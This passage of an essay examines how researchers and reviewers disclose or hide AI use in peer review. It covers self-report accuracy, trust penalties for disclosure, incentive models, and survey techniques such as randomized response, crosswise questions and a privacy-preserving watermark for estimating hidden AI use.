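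ICML's permissive policy drew a similar line, allowing help with understanding and polishing but not with judging the paper. If reviewers misremember in the same way, they will tend to declare the permitted help and leave out the forbidden help, even when they are trying to be honest. The size of their error would probably differ, because the participants were summarising months of chats about their private lives, while a reviewer describes a few hours' work on one paper. Some participants may also have preferred a more flattering answer, or understood the roles differently from how the software defined them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the software's report on them was accurate.

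Most studies of AI use have no such records to compare with. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), students reported how many prompts they had used for an assignment and whether the model had served as an assistant, a peer or an expert. The researchers warn that heavy users may have miscounted and that students may have interpreted the labels differently, and recommend checking such answers against server logs.

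People also underestimate how much they will use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would use AI for simple tasks such as adding two numbers, and gave the same tasks to another group. The first group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but the second used it for 47%. This finding is relevant to promises such as the certification that NIH reviewers sign before their meeting. A reviewer may sign it sincerely and later ask a chatbot a small question, although an explicit ban would presumably deter many people who were free to use AI in the experiment. The finding is not evidence about memory, because the people who made the forecasts were not the people who did the tasks.

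### Judging how much AI helped

Even people who remember using AI can be wrong about what difference it made. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had reported the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression did not match their own records.

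The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers are therefore probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but the second experiment does not show whether they have become better at judging how much AI affects their speed.

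METR remains wary of such estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work.

The trial is only indirect evidence about reviewers, but it gives a reason to distrust claims about AI's effect, such as "AI played only a minor role in my assessment". It gives no reason to distrust a plain "yes" or "no" about AI use, because nothing in it suggests that the developers forgot which tasks they had done with AI. Reviewers at ICML also made claims about AI's effect. Among those who had used a model, 76% said it had saved them time and 76% said it had improved their reviews. One reviewer told Kim and colleagues that they had sometimes been "influenced by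 the LLM to change the final judgment". Others may have been influenced without noticing, and they could honestly declare that the judgement was entirely their own.

### "I checked the output"

Claims to have checked a model's output are even harder to evaluate. In ICML's survey, 84% of AI users said they had verified the output very or extremely carefully, but the survey was anonymous, so Kim and colleagues could not compare these answers with the reviews.

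The question also left "carefully" undefined. If a model corrected the grammar, checking means making sure each sentence still has its intended meaning. If a model judged whether a proof was correct, checking means working through the proof, which may take as long as reviewing it without AI. Two reviewers could both answer "very carefully" after doing very different amounts of work.

The answers show some signs of being truthful. Reviewers who had received ICML's Gold award were more likely than others to answer "extremely carefully", which would make sense if better reviewers check more. But conscientious people may also be more likely to describe themselves as careful. The survey also left out the reviewers whom ICML had caught with its hidden phrases, who were among those most likely to have copied a model's output without checking it.

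Those hidden phrases provide a rough test of whether reviewers who were allowed to use AI checked its output. The phrases appeared in 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or nearly 1,000 reviews. A reviewer who had checked every sentence against their own opinion of the paper should have questioned at least some of them. The true number who failed to check may be much higher, because the test could detect only reviewers who had given the PDF to a model and copied text from its answer. But some of the phrases may have fitted the review well enough that even a careful reviewer saw no reason to remove them.

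## What people risk by declaring AI use and by hiding it

Reviewers and authors who understand the question and remember what they did can still decide to hide it. Declaring AI use may cost them an editor's trust, or even a paper if the venue forbids what they did. Hiding it carries the risk that someone finds out, and most people also dislike lying. A person who cares only about these costs declares AI use when

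cost of declaring < (chance of being caught × penalty) + personal cost of lying.

Suppose an author expects declaring AI use to harm her as much as a month's delay in publication. The journal imposes a one-year ban on anyone it catches hiding AI use, and she thinks she has a 5% chance of being caught. Hiding it then means an expected delay of 0.6 months, which is less harmful to her than declaring. She will declare only if lying bothers her more than a further 0.4 months' delay would.

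### How large the penalty has to be

Data from ICML 2026 give a rough estimate of the chance of being caught. Hidden marks flagged 1.5% of the reviews written under the conference's ban on language models, while the anonymous survey and the text detector suggest that the true rate of AI use was between 22.5% and about 50%. If so, the marks caught between 3% (1.5 out of 50) and about 7% (1.5 out of 22.5) of the breaches. To give someone with no qualms about lying a reason to declare AI use, the penalty for hiding it would therefore have to be about 15 to 33 times as large as what they would lose by declaring it.

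This range is very rough because it combines a share of reviewers (22.5%) with a share of reviews (1.5%), and a reviewer with four or five reviews could be caught on any of them. ICML caught 506 of about 11,300 reviewers under the ban, or 4.5%. If 26% of those reviewers broke the ban (the survey's figure with the excluded violators added back), a rule-breaker's chance of being caught was about 17%, and the penalty would need to be only 6 times the loss from declaring. If half broke it, the chance was 9% and the penalty would need to be 11 times that loss.

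The risk of being caught also varied widely between reviewers, and those who only had a model polish a finished draft faced almost none. People decide based on how likely they think they are to be caught, and reviewers who had heard about the hidden marks could avoid them. ICML's reviewers also never faced exactly the choice between declaring AI use and hiding it, because their form gave them no way to declare it.

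Even with the higher estimates, the expected penalty was small. ICML rejected the papers of reviewers it caught, but it accepts only about 27% of papers. For a reviewer with one submission, being caught therefore cut the chance of acceptance from about 27%, on average, to zero. Given a 3% to 17% chance of being caught, the expected loss was about 1 to 5 percentage points, plus the embarrassment.

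A harsher penalty encourages reviewers to declare AI use only if declaring it doesn't trigger the penalty. Suppose a venue punishes reviewers who declare AI use as severely as those caught hiding it. A reviewer with a 5% chance of being caught would then declare only if the personal burden of lying outweighed 95% of the penalty. Doubling the penalty would double that threshold and make honesty even less attractive.

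### The cost in trust and reputation

Where a venue allows AI, the main risk of declaring it is losing other people's trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Glessmer (2025) notes in a blog post that the grading experiment also included a professor who had used a teaching assistant. Students trusted that professor more than the one who had used AI, so delegation alone does not explain the loss of trust.

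Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, a statement included in many journals' template declarations. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also fell, though less, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust dropped further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, saw a similar trade-off among 1,500 people who read public health messages. Announcing at the start that AI had generated a message made it less credible, while revealing this afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. In the decision rule, the damage from exposure is part of the penalty, so it is weighted by the chance of being caught. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure but happens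 one time in ten, someone who doesn't mind lying can still expect to lose less trust by hiding AI use.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), by the same two researchers, examines why trust falls. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The first group also considered his way of working less typical, and him less committed and less sincere. Schilke and Reimann argue that an unusual practice makes people look more closely and then doubt the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal, and it should be smaller for a methods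 section than for a dismissal letter.

People who use AI also appear less competent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants expected employees who used AI to be rated as less competent and less motivated, and rated them that way themselves. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes the second experiment, in which 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either other group, whatever the employee's age, gender or job. A poster on an earlier version of the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), adds a hiring task in which participants' own earnings depended on their choices. Participants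 who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

In the experiment closest to peer review, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025, *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*) had software engineers review identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed that AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. If the same holds in science, a rule that asks everyone for the same declaration would harm some people more than others.

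Most of these experiments compare disclosing AI use with saying nothing, but a compulsory question requires a "yes" or a "no". One study, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), compared those two answers by asking 1,030 people to assess advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

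### Experiments with abstracts and papers

Machine learning experts reacted differently to scientific abstracts. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They used three abstracts for each of 150 papers written before ChatGPT: the original, a version edited by the model Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the model wrote from the rest of the paper. The researchers told some participants how each abstract was produced and asked the others to guess. All participants rated the abstracts on scales from −2 to 2. The table gives the average trust scores.

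| Abstract | Readers who knew its origin | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by the model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who knew the origin gave higher scores to all three kinds, but the difference for abstracts written entirely by the model was only 0.03. The researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the two groups differed from each other, and there were few participants, so the gaps could be partly due to chance. When participants then saw all three versions of an abstract together, 55% of those who knew the origins preferred the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

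The trust experiments compared disclosure with a different alternative, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict this result. Schilke and Reimann compared a director who disclosed AI use with one for whom AI was not mentioned. Akpinar and colleagues compared readers who knew a text's origin with readers asked to look for signs of AI. The second group identified the origin correctly in 35 of 98 cases, hardly better than chance, and their comments show that they looked for suspicious phrases instead of weighing the results. One suspected that a language model had written a human's text because it seemed to come from a non-native speaker. A declaration may therefore help an author whose editor already suspects AI and harm one whose editor suspects nothing. The readers also had no decision to make about the paper, and they learned about the AI use from the researchers instead of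 from an author who chose to reveal it.

Readers differ in their attitudes too. Akpinar and colleagues grouped participants by their answers to questions about AI. About 39% strongly favoured disclosure and also liked AI, 35% liked AI but did not think authors should always have to disclose its use, and 26% were sceptical of AI. Authors cannot choose who will judge their paper. If a quarter of all evaluators held AI use against an author, a paper judged by an editor and three reviewers would have a 68% chance of being seen by at least one of them.

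AI systems that review papers may also react to a declaration. Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of the AI-use sections, using statements that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers, including models from Anthropic and Google, then rated the versions on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research had no significant effect on ratings. They changed the average by between −0.07 and +0.13 points compared with a statement of no AI use, and the margins of error rule out an average loss of more than about 0.2 points. But statements that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. The largest drop came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it rated papers without first writing a review.

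An intermediate statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step. Three of the six reviewers rated papers with this statement significantly lower, by up to 0.48 points. Leysen and colleagues then simulated a venue where one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers, and added a declaration of agent use to a single accepted paper. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, this paper was 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected than if the same reviewer had rated it again without the declaration. An author could avoid this added risk by declaring "help with code" instead, which would be true but incomplete.

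The simulated author was the only one to declare agent use. The venue accepts a fixed share of papers, so a penalty that lowered every paper's rating equally would not change which papers were accepted. How much declaring lowers an author's chances of acceptance therefore depends partly on how many others declare, and the first to declare may be hurt most.

These results do not show how human reviewers would react. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has changed only a paper's AI-use statement and measured the effect on a human reviewer's rating. They point to some indirect evidence, including that Sharma, Joachims and Dean found human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers, but not to strong ones, if the text showed signs of AI. There is even less evidence about reviewers who declare their own AI use. An area chair might give such a review less weight, and authors who disagreed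 with it might use the declaration to challenge it.

### What people say about hiding AI use

In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, an early survey by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), 112 of 180 AI chatbot users (62%) said they had at some point kept their use secret. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it is weak evidence about science because only 3% of the cases people described concerned academic writing. Another 36% concerned sensitive topics such as health or sex, where people mostly wanted to hide the subject of the conversation.

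In an experiment in the winter of 2023–24, the same researchers asked 300 users to imagine using a chatbot for one of six tasks. Of the 50 who imagined using it for academic writing, 70% said they would not mention it unprompted and 50% said they would hide it even if asked. For a general information search, the figures were 40% and 16%. At least one in five participants in the academic scenario would therefore not volunteer that they had used a chatbot, but would not hide it if asked. These people would rather admit their AI use than lie about it, so asking them directly can reveal use that voluntary disclosure would miss.

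Participants expected more disapproval from others than they felt themselves. In the schoolwork scenario, only 10% thought that using a chatbot was immoral, but 70% expected others to consider it unethical or inappropriate. Expected disapproval accounted for about 89% of the effect of task type on people's willingness to hide AI use when asked, although the statistical model fitted the data poorly by one measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate others' disapproval, in which case correcting that impression would encourage disclosure. But later experiments by Reif and colleagues suggest that much of the fear is justified.

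Writers may also hide AI help even when they do not regard the words as their own. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on the "AI ghostwriter effect" in which people wrote postcards with a language model. The participants did not consider themselves authors of the generated text, yet they refrained from naming AI as the author.

Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) give more recent figures in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*. Their employer, the publisher Springer Nature, surveyed over 1,000 researchers in 2025. One third said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% that they always did. If these shares cover all respondents, some of that third had nothing to disclose, since only 69% used AI frequently or occasionally. In medicine, 70% said they always disclosed and 9% that they never did.

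The medical survey answers are hard to reconcile with what journals receive. At JAMA Network, authors declared AI use in about 6% of manuscripts in October 2025. If they declared 70% of their AI use, no more than about 9% of manuscripts involved AI. Yet a detector flagged 36% of abstracts submitted to AACR's cancer journals earlier that year. Exemptions for language editing could explain some of the gap, but social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that look good to others, probably explains some of it too.

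Researchers who explain why they hide AI use often mention fear. Avi Staiman, who trains researchers in using AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that authors keep quiet mainly because a single hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. He says many trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues'. Some also know that publishers rarely check, he adds. Staiman owns a manuscript-editing company, which has seen a surge of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. Those customers are paying to reduce their chance of being caught. His account is based on conversations, not a survey, but it fits He and Bu's explanation for the low declared rates in their study. Times Higher Education reported that they thought authors might fear doubts about their originality and stricter scrutiny.

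### Why silence does not give people away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for expecting people to disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can prove it with a free certificate that nobody can fake. Buyers at first value goods without a certificate at the average, 50, so every seller with better goods than that shows one. The remaining goods then average 25, which gives sellers with goods above 25 a reason to show their certificates too. This continues until only the worst goods have no certificate, and buyers treat a missing certificate as proof of the lowest quality.

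Applied to AI, the argument assumes that evaluators prefer work done with less of it. Authors who had used none would say so. Those who had used it only to correct their grammar would then disclose that, to avoid being mistaken for heavier users. This would continue, without any venue having to punish anyone, until only people who had let a model do everything stayed silent.

The argument fails at its first step because no author can prove that they used no AI. Someone who had a model write the whole paper can deny using AI just as easily as someone who wrote it unaided, so an evaluator has little reason to believe either of them. Suspecting everyone who denies AI use doesn't solve the problem, because in the hypothetical conference described earlier, an area chair who treated every "no" as a lie would be wrong 71% of the time.

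Declaring AI use also carries a penalty, whereas the certificates were free. If a certificate cost 10, sellers with goods worth less than 20 would not buy one. Their goods would be worth 10 on average, so a seller with goods worth exactly 20 would end up with 10 whether or not they bought a certificate. A fixed price thus keeps sellers of the least valuable goods silent. The penalty for declaring AI use probably rises with the amount of use, as it did with the AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested, so the people whose declarations matter most have the strongest reason not to make them. Schilke and Reimann warn that a disclosure rule without effective enforcement burdens those who obey it.

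Evaluators would also have to notice that a declaration was missing and find that suspicious. In Long's experiment, people who read professional-quality messages did not suspect AI unless someone told them about it. At JAMA Network, about 94% of manuscripts arrived without a declaration of AI use even in the month when declarations were most common. An editor who treated a missing declaration as suspicious would have to distrust nearly all authors, including those who had not used AI.

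Every paper in the ICLR 2027 sample that Leysen and colleagues read declared some AI use, but this is only weak support for the economists' argument, because ICLR had made the section compulsory and authors could still choose how much to admit. The safest declarations are those that admit the least, and vagueness may be safer too. In an experiment on news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers' trust fell when a detailed statement described how AI had contributed, but not when a single line mentioned it, even though about two thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed version. An author who wants to hide extensive AI use can therefore write a short line about language editing, which attracts less suspicion than a denial when every other paper declares something.

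## Randomized response: estimating hidden AI use without exposing anyone

People who expect to lose something by admitting AI use may admit it more readily if nobody can tell what their answer means. In randomized response, each person uses a chance device, such as a die, to decide how to answer and keeps the result secret. A single answer then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows the device's odds and can use them to estimate how common the behaviour is in the whole group. Warner's *Randomized Response* introduced the method in 1965 for interviews on subjects that people hesitate to discuss with a stranger.

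### Warner's method

Suppose a conference wants to know how many of its 1,000 reviewers used AI. Each reviewer picks up a banknote and looks at the last digit of its serial number. If the digit is 0 to 6, the reviewer responds to the statement "I used AI". If it is 7, 8 or 9, the reviewer responds to "I did not use AI". The reviewer reports only "yes, that is true" or "no, that is false", and never says which statement it was. (Warner gave people a spinner.)

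Let *p* be the probability of getting the first statement, here 0.7, and *π* the true share of reviewers who used AI. Users say "yes" when they get the first statement, and non-users say "yes" when they get the second. The expected share of "yes" answers is therefore

*y* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*).

Multiplying this out gives *y* = (2*p* − 1)*π* + 1 − *p*, and solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

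If 30% of the reviewers used AI, 210 of the 300 users and 210 of the 700 non-users say "yes". The conference sees 420 "yes" answers, or 42%, and calculates (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4 = 30%. The formula does not work at *p* = 0.5, because users and non-users would then say "yes" equally often.

This is the same correction that researchers apply to a text detector's flags, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to *p*. Here the researcher knows both rates because they choose *p*, whereas nobody knows a detector's true sensitivity. This advantage holds only if people follow the instructions.

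Half of the 420 "yes" answers come from reviewers who used AI, so a "yes" raises the chance that a reviewer used AI from 30% to 50%. A "no" lowers it to 16%. If a conference punished everyone who said "yes", half of those punished would not have used AI.

The price of this protection is precision. With *n* respondents, the variance of the estimate is

*π*(1 − *π*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²].

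The first term is the ordinary sampling error of a survey in which everyone answers honestly, and the second comes from the chance device. In the example they are 0.00021 and 0.00131. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 3.9 percentage points, which is how far the estimate typically strays by chance. With honest direct answers it would be 1.4 points. To match that precision with randomized response, the conference would need about seven times as many reviewers.

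But people do not always answer direct questions honestly, and a larger sample does not correct for that. If half of the 300 users denied using AI, a direct survey would report about 15%. With 1,000 reviewers, Warner's method has a smaller typical error (counting both bias and chance) than direct questioning if more than about 12% of users would lie when asked directly. With 100 reviewers, that threshold rises to nearly 40%, so the method is a poor choice for a small workshop. Both calculations assume that everyone answers honestly under randomized response.

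Moving *p* from 1 toward 0.5 gives respondents more cover but makes the estimates less precise. Warner thought experiments should determine how much cover people need before they tell the truth.

### Forced answers, unrelated questions and birthdays

Both of Warner's statements concern the sensitive subject, and respondents may suspect that a mathematical trick can reveal their real status. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues give this as one reason researchers developed alternatives in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (1998). One alternative they used is *forced response*. The respondent rolls two dice, says "yes" if they add up to 2, 3 or 4, says "no" if they add up to 11 or 12, and otherwise answers the sensitive question truthfully. The dice force a "yes" one time in six and a "no" one time in twelve. To estimate the true rate, the researcher subtracts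 1/6 from the share of "yes" answers and divides by 3/4.

In the *unrelated-question* variant, the device sends some people to a harmless question instead, such as whether their mother was born in an even-numbered month. If a person gets the harmless question with probability *u*, and a share *h* of people would answer "yes" to it, then

*π* = (*y* − *uh*) / (1 − *u*).

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), used a randomizing device that works well online. They asked people to think of an acquaintance and take the first digit of that person's house number. Low first digits are much more common than high ones, and a digit from 1 to 5 should come up 77.8% of the time. When the researchers checked, the figure was 78.4%.

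The *crosswise model* needs no randomizing device. A reviewer would see two questions together, such as "Did you use AI for this review?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and report only whether the two answers are the same or different, so neither reply is an admission of AI use. As *More than random responding* explains, the formula is Warner's, but *y* is now the share who answer "same" and *p* is the share of people born in those months, about one in six.

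The table compares the methods for 1,000 honest reviewers, of whom 30% used AI. The forced-response and unrelated-question rows use the odds just described, and the unrelated-question row also assumes that half of people would answer "yes" to the harmless question.

| Method | Answer that points to AI use | Chance that someone who gives it used AI | Standard error (points) | Sample needed, compared with honest direct answers |
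|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Yes" | 100% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Warner, *p* = 0.7 | "Yes" | 50% | 3.9 | 7.3 times |
| Crosswise, *p* = 1/6 | "Different" | 68% | 2.3 | 2.5 times |
| Forced response | "Yes" | 70% | 2.1 | 2.0 times |
| Unrelated question | "Yes" | 77% | 1.9 | 1.8 times |

The newer designs look far more efficient, but with these settings much of the gain comes from protecting respondents' privacy less. Respondents may not notice the weaker protection. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite a finding that people overestimate how often the dice force an answer, and so feel safer than they are.

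### Tests on people whose secret was known

The best test of such a method uses people whose behaviour the researchers already know. Van der Heijden and colleagues interviewed social security claimants in three Dutch cities, some of whom the authorities had penalised for fraud between 1991 and 1994. The interviewers did not know which claimants these were, and the claimants did not know that the researchers would find out. The interviewers asked whether the claimants had ever failed to declare part of their income, and the true answer was "yes" for everyone who had been caught hiding income.

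In face-to-face interviews, 25% of 99 offenders admitted the offence, as did 19% of the 47 who typed their answers into a computer. The estimate was 43% with forced response (96 people) and 49% with a card method (105 people). In the card method, people drew one card from each of two stacks, the first with 80% red cards and the second with 20%. They named the colour of the card from the first stack if their true answer was "yes" and from the second if it was "no", so they never had to say either word.

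Randomized response thus roughly doubled the share of true admissions, yet about half of the offenders still denied fraud for which the authorities had already punished them. Some may not have thought of what they did as fraud, since officials also counted offenses such as reporting a new job late. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't think a grammar tool counts as AI would wrongly deny using AI under any of these methods. The procedure was also an obstacle, since interviewers judged that 17% of respondents found the dice hard to understand and 21% the cards.

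The card method did better in a follow-up with the general Dutch population. It estimated that 30% of people had a personal loan above 1,000 guilders, the same as the national credit register, while direct questions gave 16%. With 292 respondents, the standard error was nearly 5 percentage points, so the exact match is partly luck. Having a loan is also much less embarrassing than committing fraud.

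*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies of this kind, including the Dutch one. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on paper questionnaires and 62% on computers. The advantage over face-to-face interviews was small, and in two of the six studies, interviewers who asked directly got more truthful answers.

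Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also combined 32 studies in which the researchers didn't know the true answers. They judged randomized response to give the better estimate for 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage tended to grow with the sensitivity of the subject. For most questions, they counted a higher rate of the embarrassing behaviour as better. That is reasonable if people lie only to look good, but wrong if the procedure leads innocent people to report things they never did. The six validation studies could not detect such false reports because they counted only false denials.

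### Careless answers that look like confessions

Someone who skips the instructions and clicks at random in a crosswise survey answers "same" half the time. Put *y* = 0.5 into the formula and the result is always 50%, whatever *p* is. So if a share *r* of respondents answers at random, the survey will on average report

(1 − *r*)*π* + *r*/2.

If 5% of reviewers used AI and 10% answered at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 5% = 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. The same share of random answers adds only 2 points at a true rate of 30%, and nothing at 50%. The error is worst when AI use is rare, as a conference hopes it will be after banning AI.

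Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model for false positives by asking about two things almost nobody has experienced. Their German online survey of 1,685 people asked whether respondents had ever received a donor organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. Among those asked directly, none of 548 reported a transplant and 2 of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise model put the rates at 8% and 5%. Random clicking by 16% and 10% of respondents would be enough to produce those figures, but the study found no single cause that explained them.

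Such errors can stay hidden even when researchers know the true total. In the same survey, a harmless question about school qualifications had a false-positive rate of 7%, but the estimate was still about right because false denials cancelled the false admissions. The Dutch loan figure could be right for the same reason. However, a question in the Dutch survey about voting for far-right parties gave 0%, which suggests the card method produced few false admissions.

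Höglinger and Jann tested the crosswise, forced-response and unrelated-question methods on about 6,000 American online workers. Each played one of two dice games with a two-dollar bonus that they could win by lying, and later answered a question about whether they had been honest. In one game, the software recorded the roll. In the other, players predicted the roll privately, so the researchers inferred the number of cheats from how far the share of claimed wins exceeded one in six.

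The forced-response and unrelated-question methods did not reduce misreporting. The crosswise model reduced false denials but produced many false admissions, and overall none of the three did better than asking directly. Comparing only the estimated cheating rates would have made the crosswise model seem the most accurate, because its estimate was about 15% and every other method's was 5% or less.

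This casts doubt on much of the evidence for the crosswise model. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas found that its estimates averaged 4.88 percentage points higher than those from direct questions, across 141 items. More honest answers could explain the difference, but so could 12% of respondents answering at random, if one person in ten had the trait.

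The model has some support. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, told some of 1,946 students to fake their answers to look good. This badly distorted direct answers about a traffic offence but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. Resistance to deliberate faking is valuable, but it is little evidence of how the model performs when people do not read the instructions. Schnapp, in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*, proposes asking respondents whether they answered at random and correcting for the share who say they did. In the example above, subtracting 5 points from 9.5% and dividing by 0.9 restores the true 5%. Schnapp tried this on only 103 people, and it depends on careless respondents accurately reporting that they answered at random.

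### Innocent people who refuse to say "yes"

Randomized response can also underestimate how common a behaviour is. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments, reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, in which the technique repeatedly gave lower rates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. They traced this to respondents who had done nothing wrong and feared that others would mistake a harmless answer for a confession. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented the behaviour as desirable.

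Forced response can produce a negative estimate when reviewers don't follow the dice. If no reviewer used AI, 16.7% should still answer "yes" because their roll requires it. If half of those reviewers refuse, the share falls to 8.3%, and the estimate is (8.3 − 16.7)/0.75, or about −11%. The researcher can at least see that a negative estimate is wrong. If the true rate were 30% and half of the non-users required to say "yes" refused, the estimate would be 22%, which is too low but believable.

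This fear could be strong among reviewers, because someone who had obeyed ICML's ban on AI might have to answer "yes" to a conference that had just rejected 497 papers over violations of that ban. The crosswise model avoids the word "yes", which should help, but it is also the variant whose false admissions are best documented.

Some people don't follow the randomized response procedure. *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) found respondents unable or unwilling to do so in a telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults about voting. *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design* (Van den Hout, Böckenholt and van der Heijden, 2010) suggests combining randomized response with direct questions, then using both sets of answers to estimate how many people disobey the instructions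 and how many have the trait.

The older results are more encouraging than the newer ones, perhaps partly because most of the studies that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined used interviewers or paper forms. A conference would run its survey online, with nobody present to explain the procedure again. Reviewers at a machine learning conference should find the arithmetic easier than most respondents do, though.

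### What the method could add for reviewers

No published study appears to have used randomized response to measure AI use by reviewers or researchers. Kim and colleagues asked ICML's reviewers direct questions in their anonymous survey. With the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, Warner's method with *p* = 0.7 would have had a standard error of at most 4.6 percentage points, and the crosswise model with birthdays at most 2.8. Either method would have been precise enough to distinguish the 22.5% who admitted AI use from the 50% or more that the text detector suggested.

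It would not have brought in the 93% of reviewers who never answered. The survey was also already anonymous, so randomization could have reassured only those who doubted that. It could make more difference on the review form itself, where reviewers sign their answers. If ICML had made such a question compulsory, all of the roughly 11,300 reviewers under the ban would have had to answer, and the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. (List experiments, which hide each answer in a count, could serve the same purpose.)

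Reviewers would have to be sure that the conference could not see the result of the chance device, so a "roll the dice" button on the conference's website would not work. The conference would also have to ask each reviewer only once. If it asked about the same fact with each of four reviews, and a reviewer in Warner's example drew a new digit and said "yes" each time, the chance that this reviewer used AI would be 93%, compared with 50% after a single "yes".

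### A watermark that measures only the group

Han and Hashimoto's *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) applies Warner's idea to the text itself, so nobody has to answer a question. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output and that someone with a secret key can detect. Most watermarks are meant to identify individual texts. Users dislike this, and Anthropic was accused of surveillance when it introduced a watermark for its model Claude in 2026. Many watermarks also disappear if another model paraphrases the text. Han and Hashimoto argue that people would have less reason to evade a watermark that revealed only how common AI text is.

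In their design, the secret key assigns every possible text a colour, green or red, with equal probability. The software checks the colour of each answer the model writes. It releases every green answer, but releases a red one only with probability e^(−*ε*) and otherwise has the model write another. *ε* sets the level of privacy. At *ε* = 1, the software releases 37% of red answers, and about 73% of the texts users receive are green, compared with about half of the texts people write themselves.

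An analyst with the key counts the green texts and calculates

share of AI texts = (share of green texts − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50).

If a model wrote 300 of 1,000 reviews, about 569 will be green, and the 30% rate can be calculated from that count. A green review has a 39% chance of being AI-written and a red one 19%, so the colour is even weaker evidence against a reviewer than a "yes" in Warner's example. This also makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points for 1,000 reviews. For the roughly 53,000 reviews written under ICML's ban, it would be just under 1 point.

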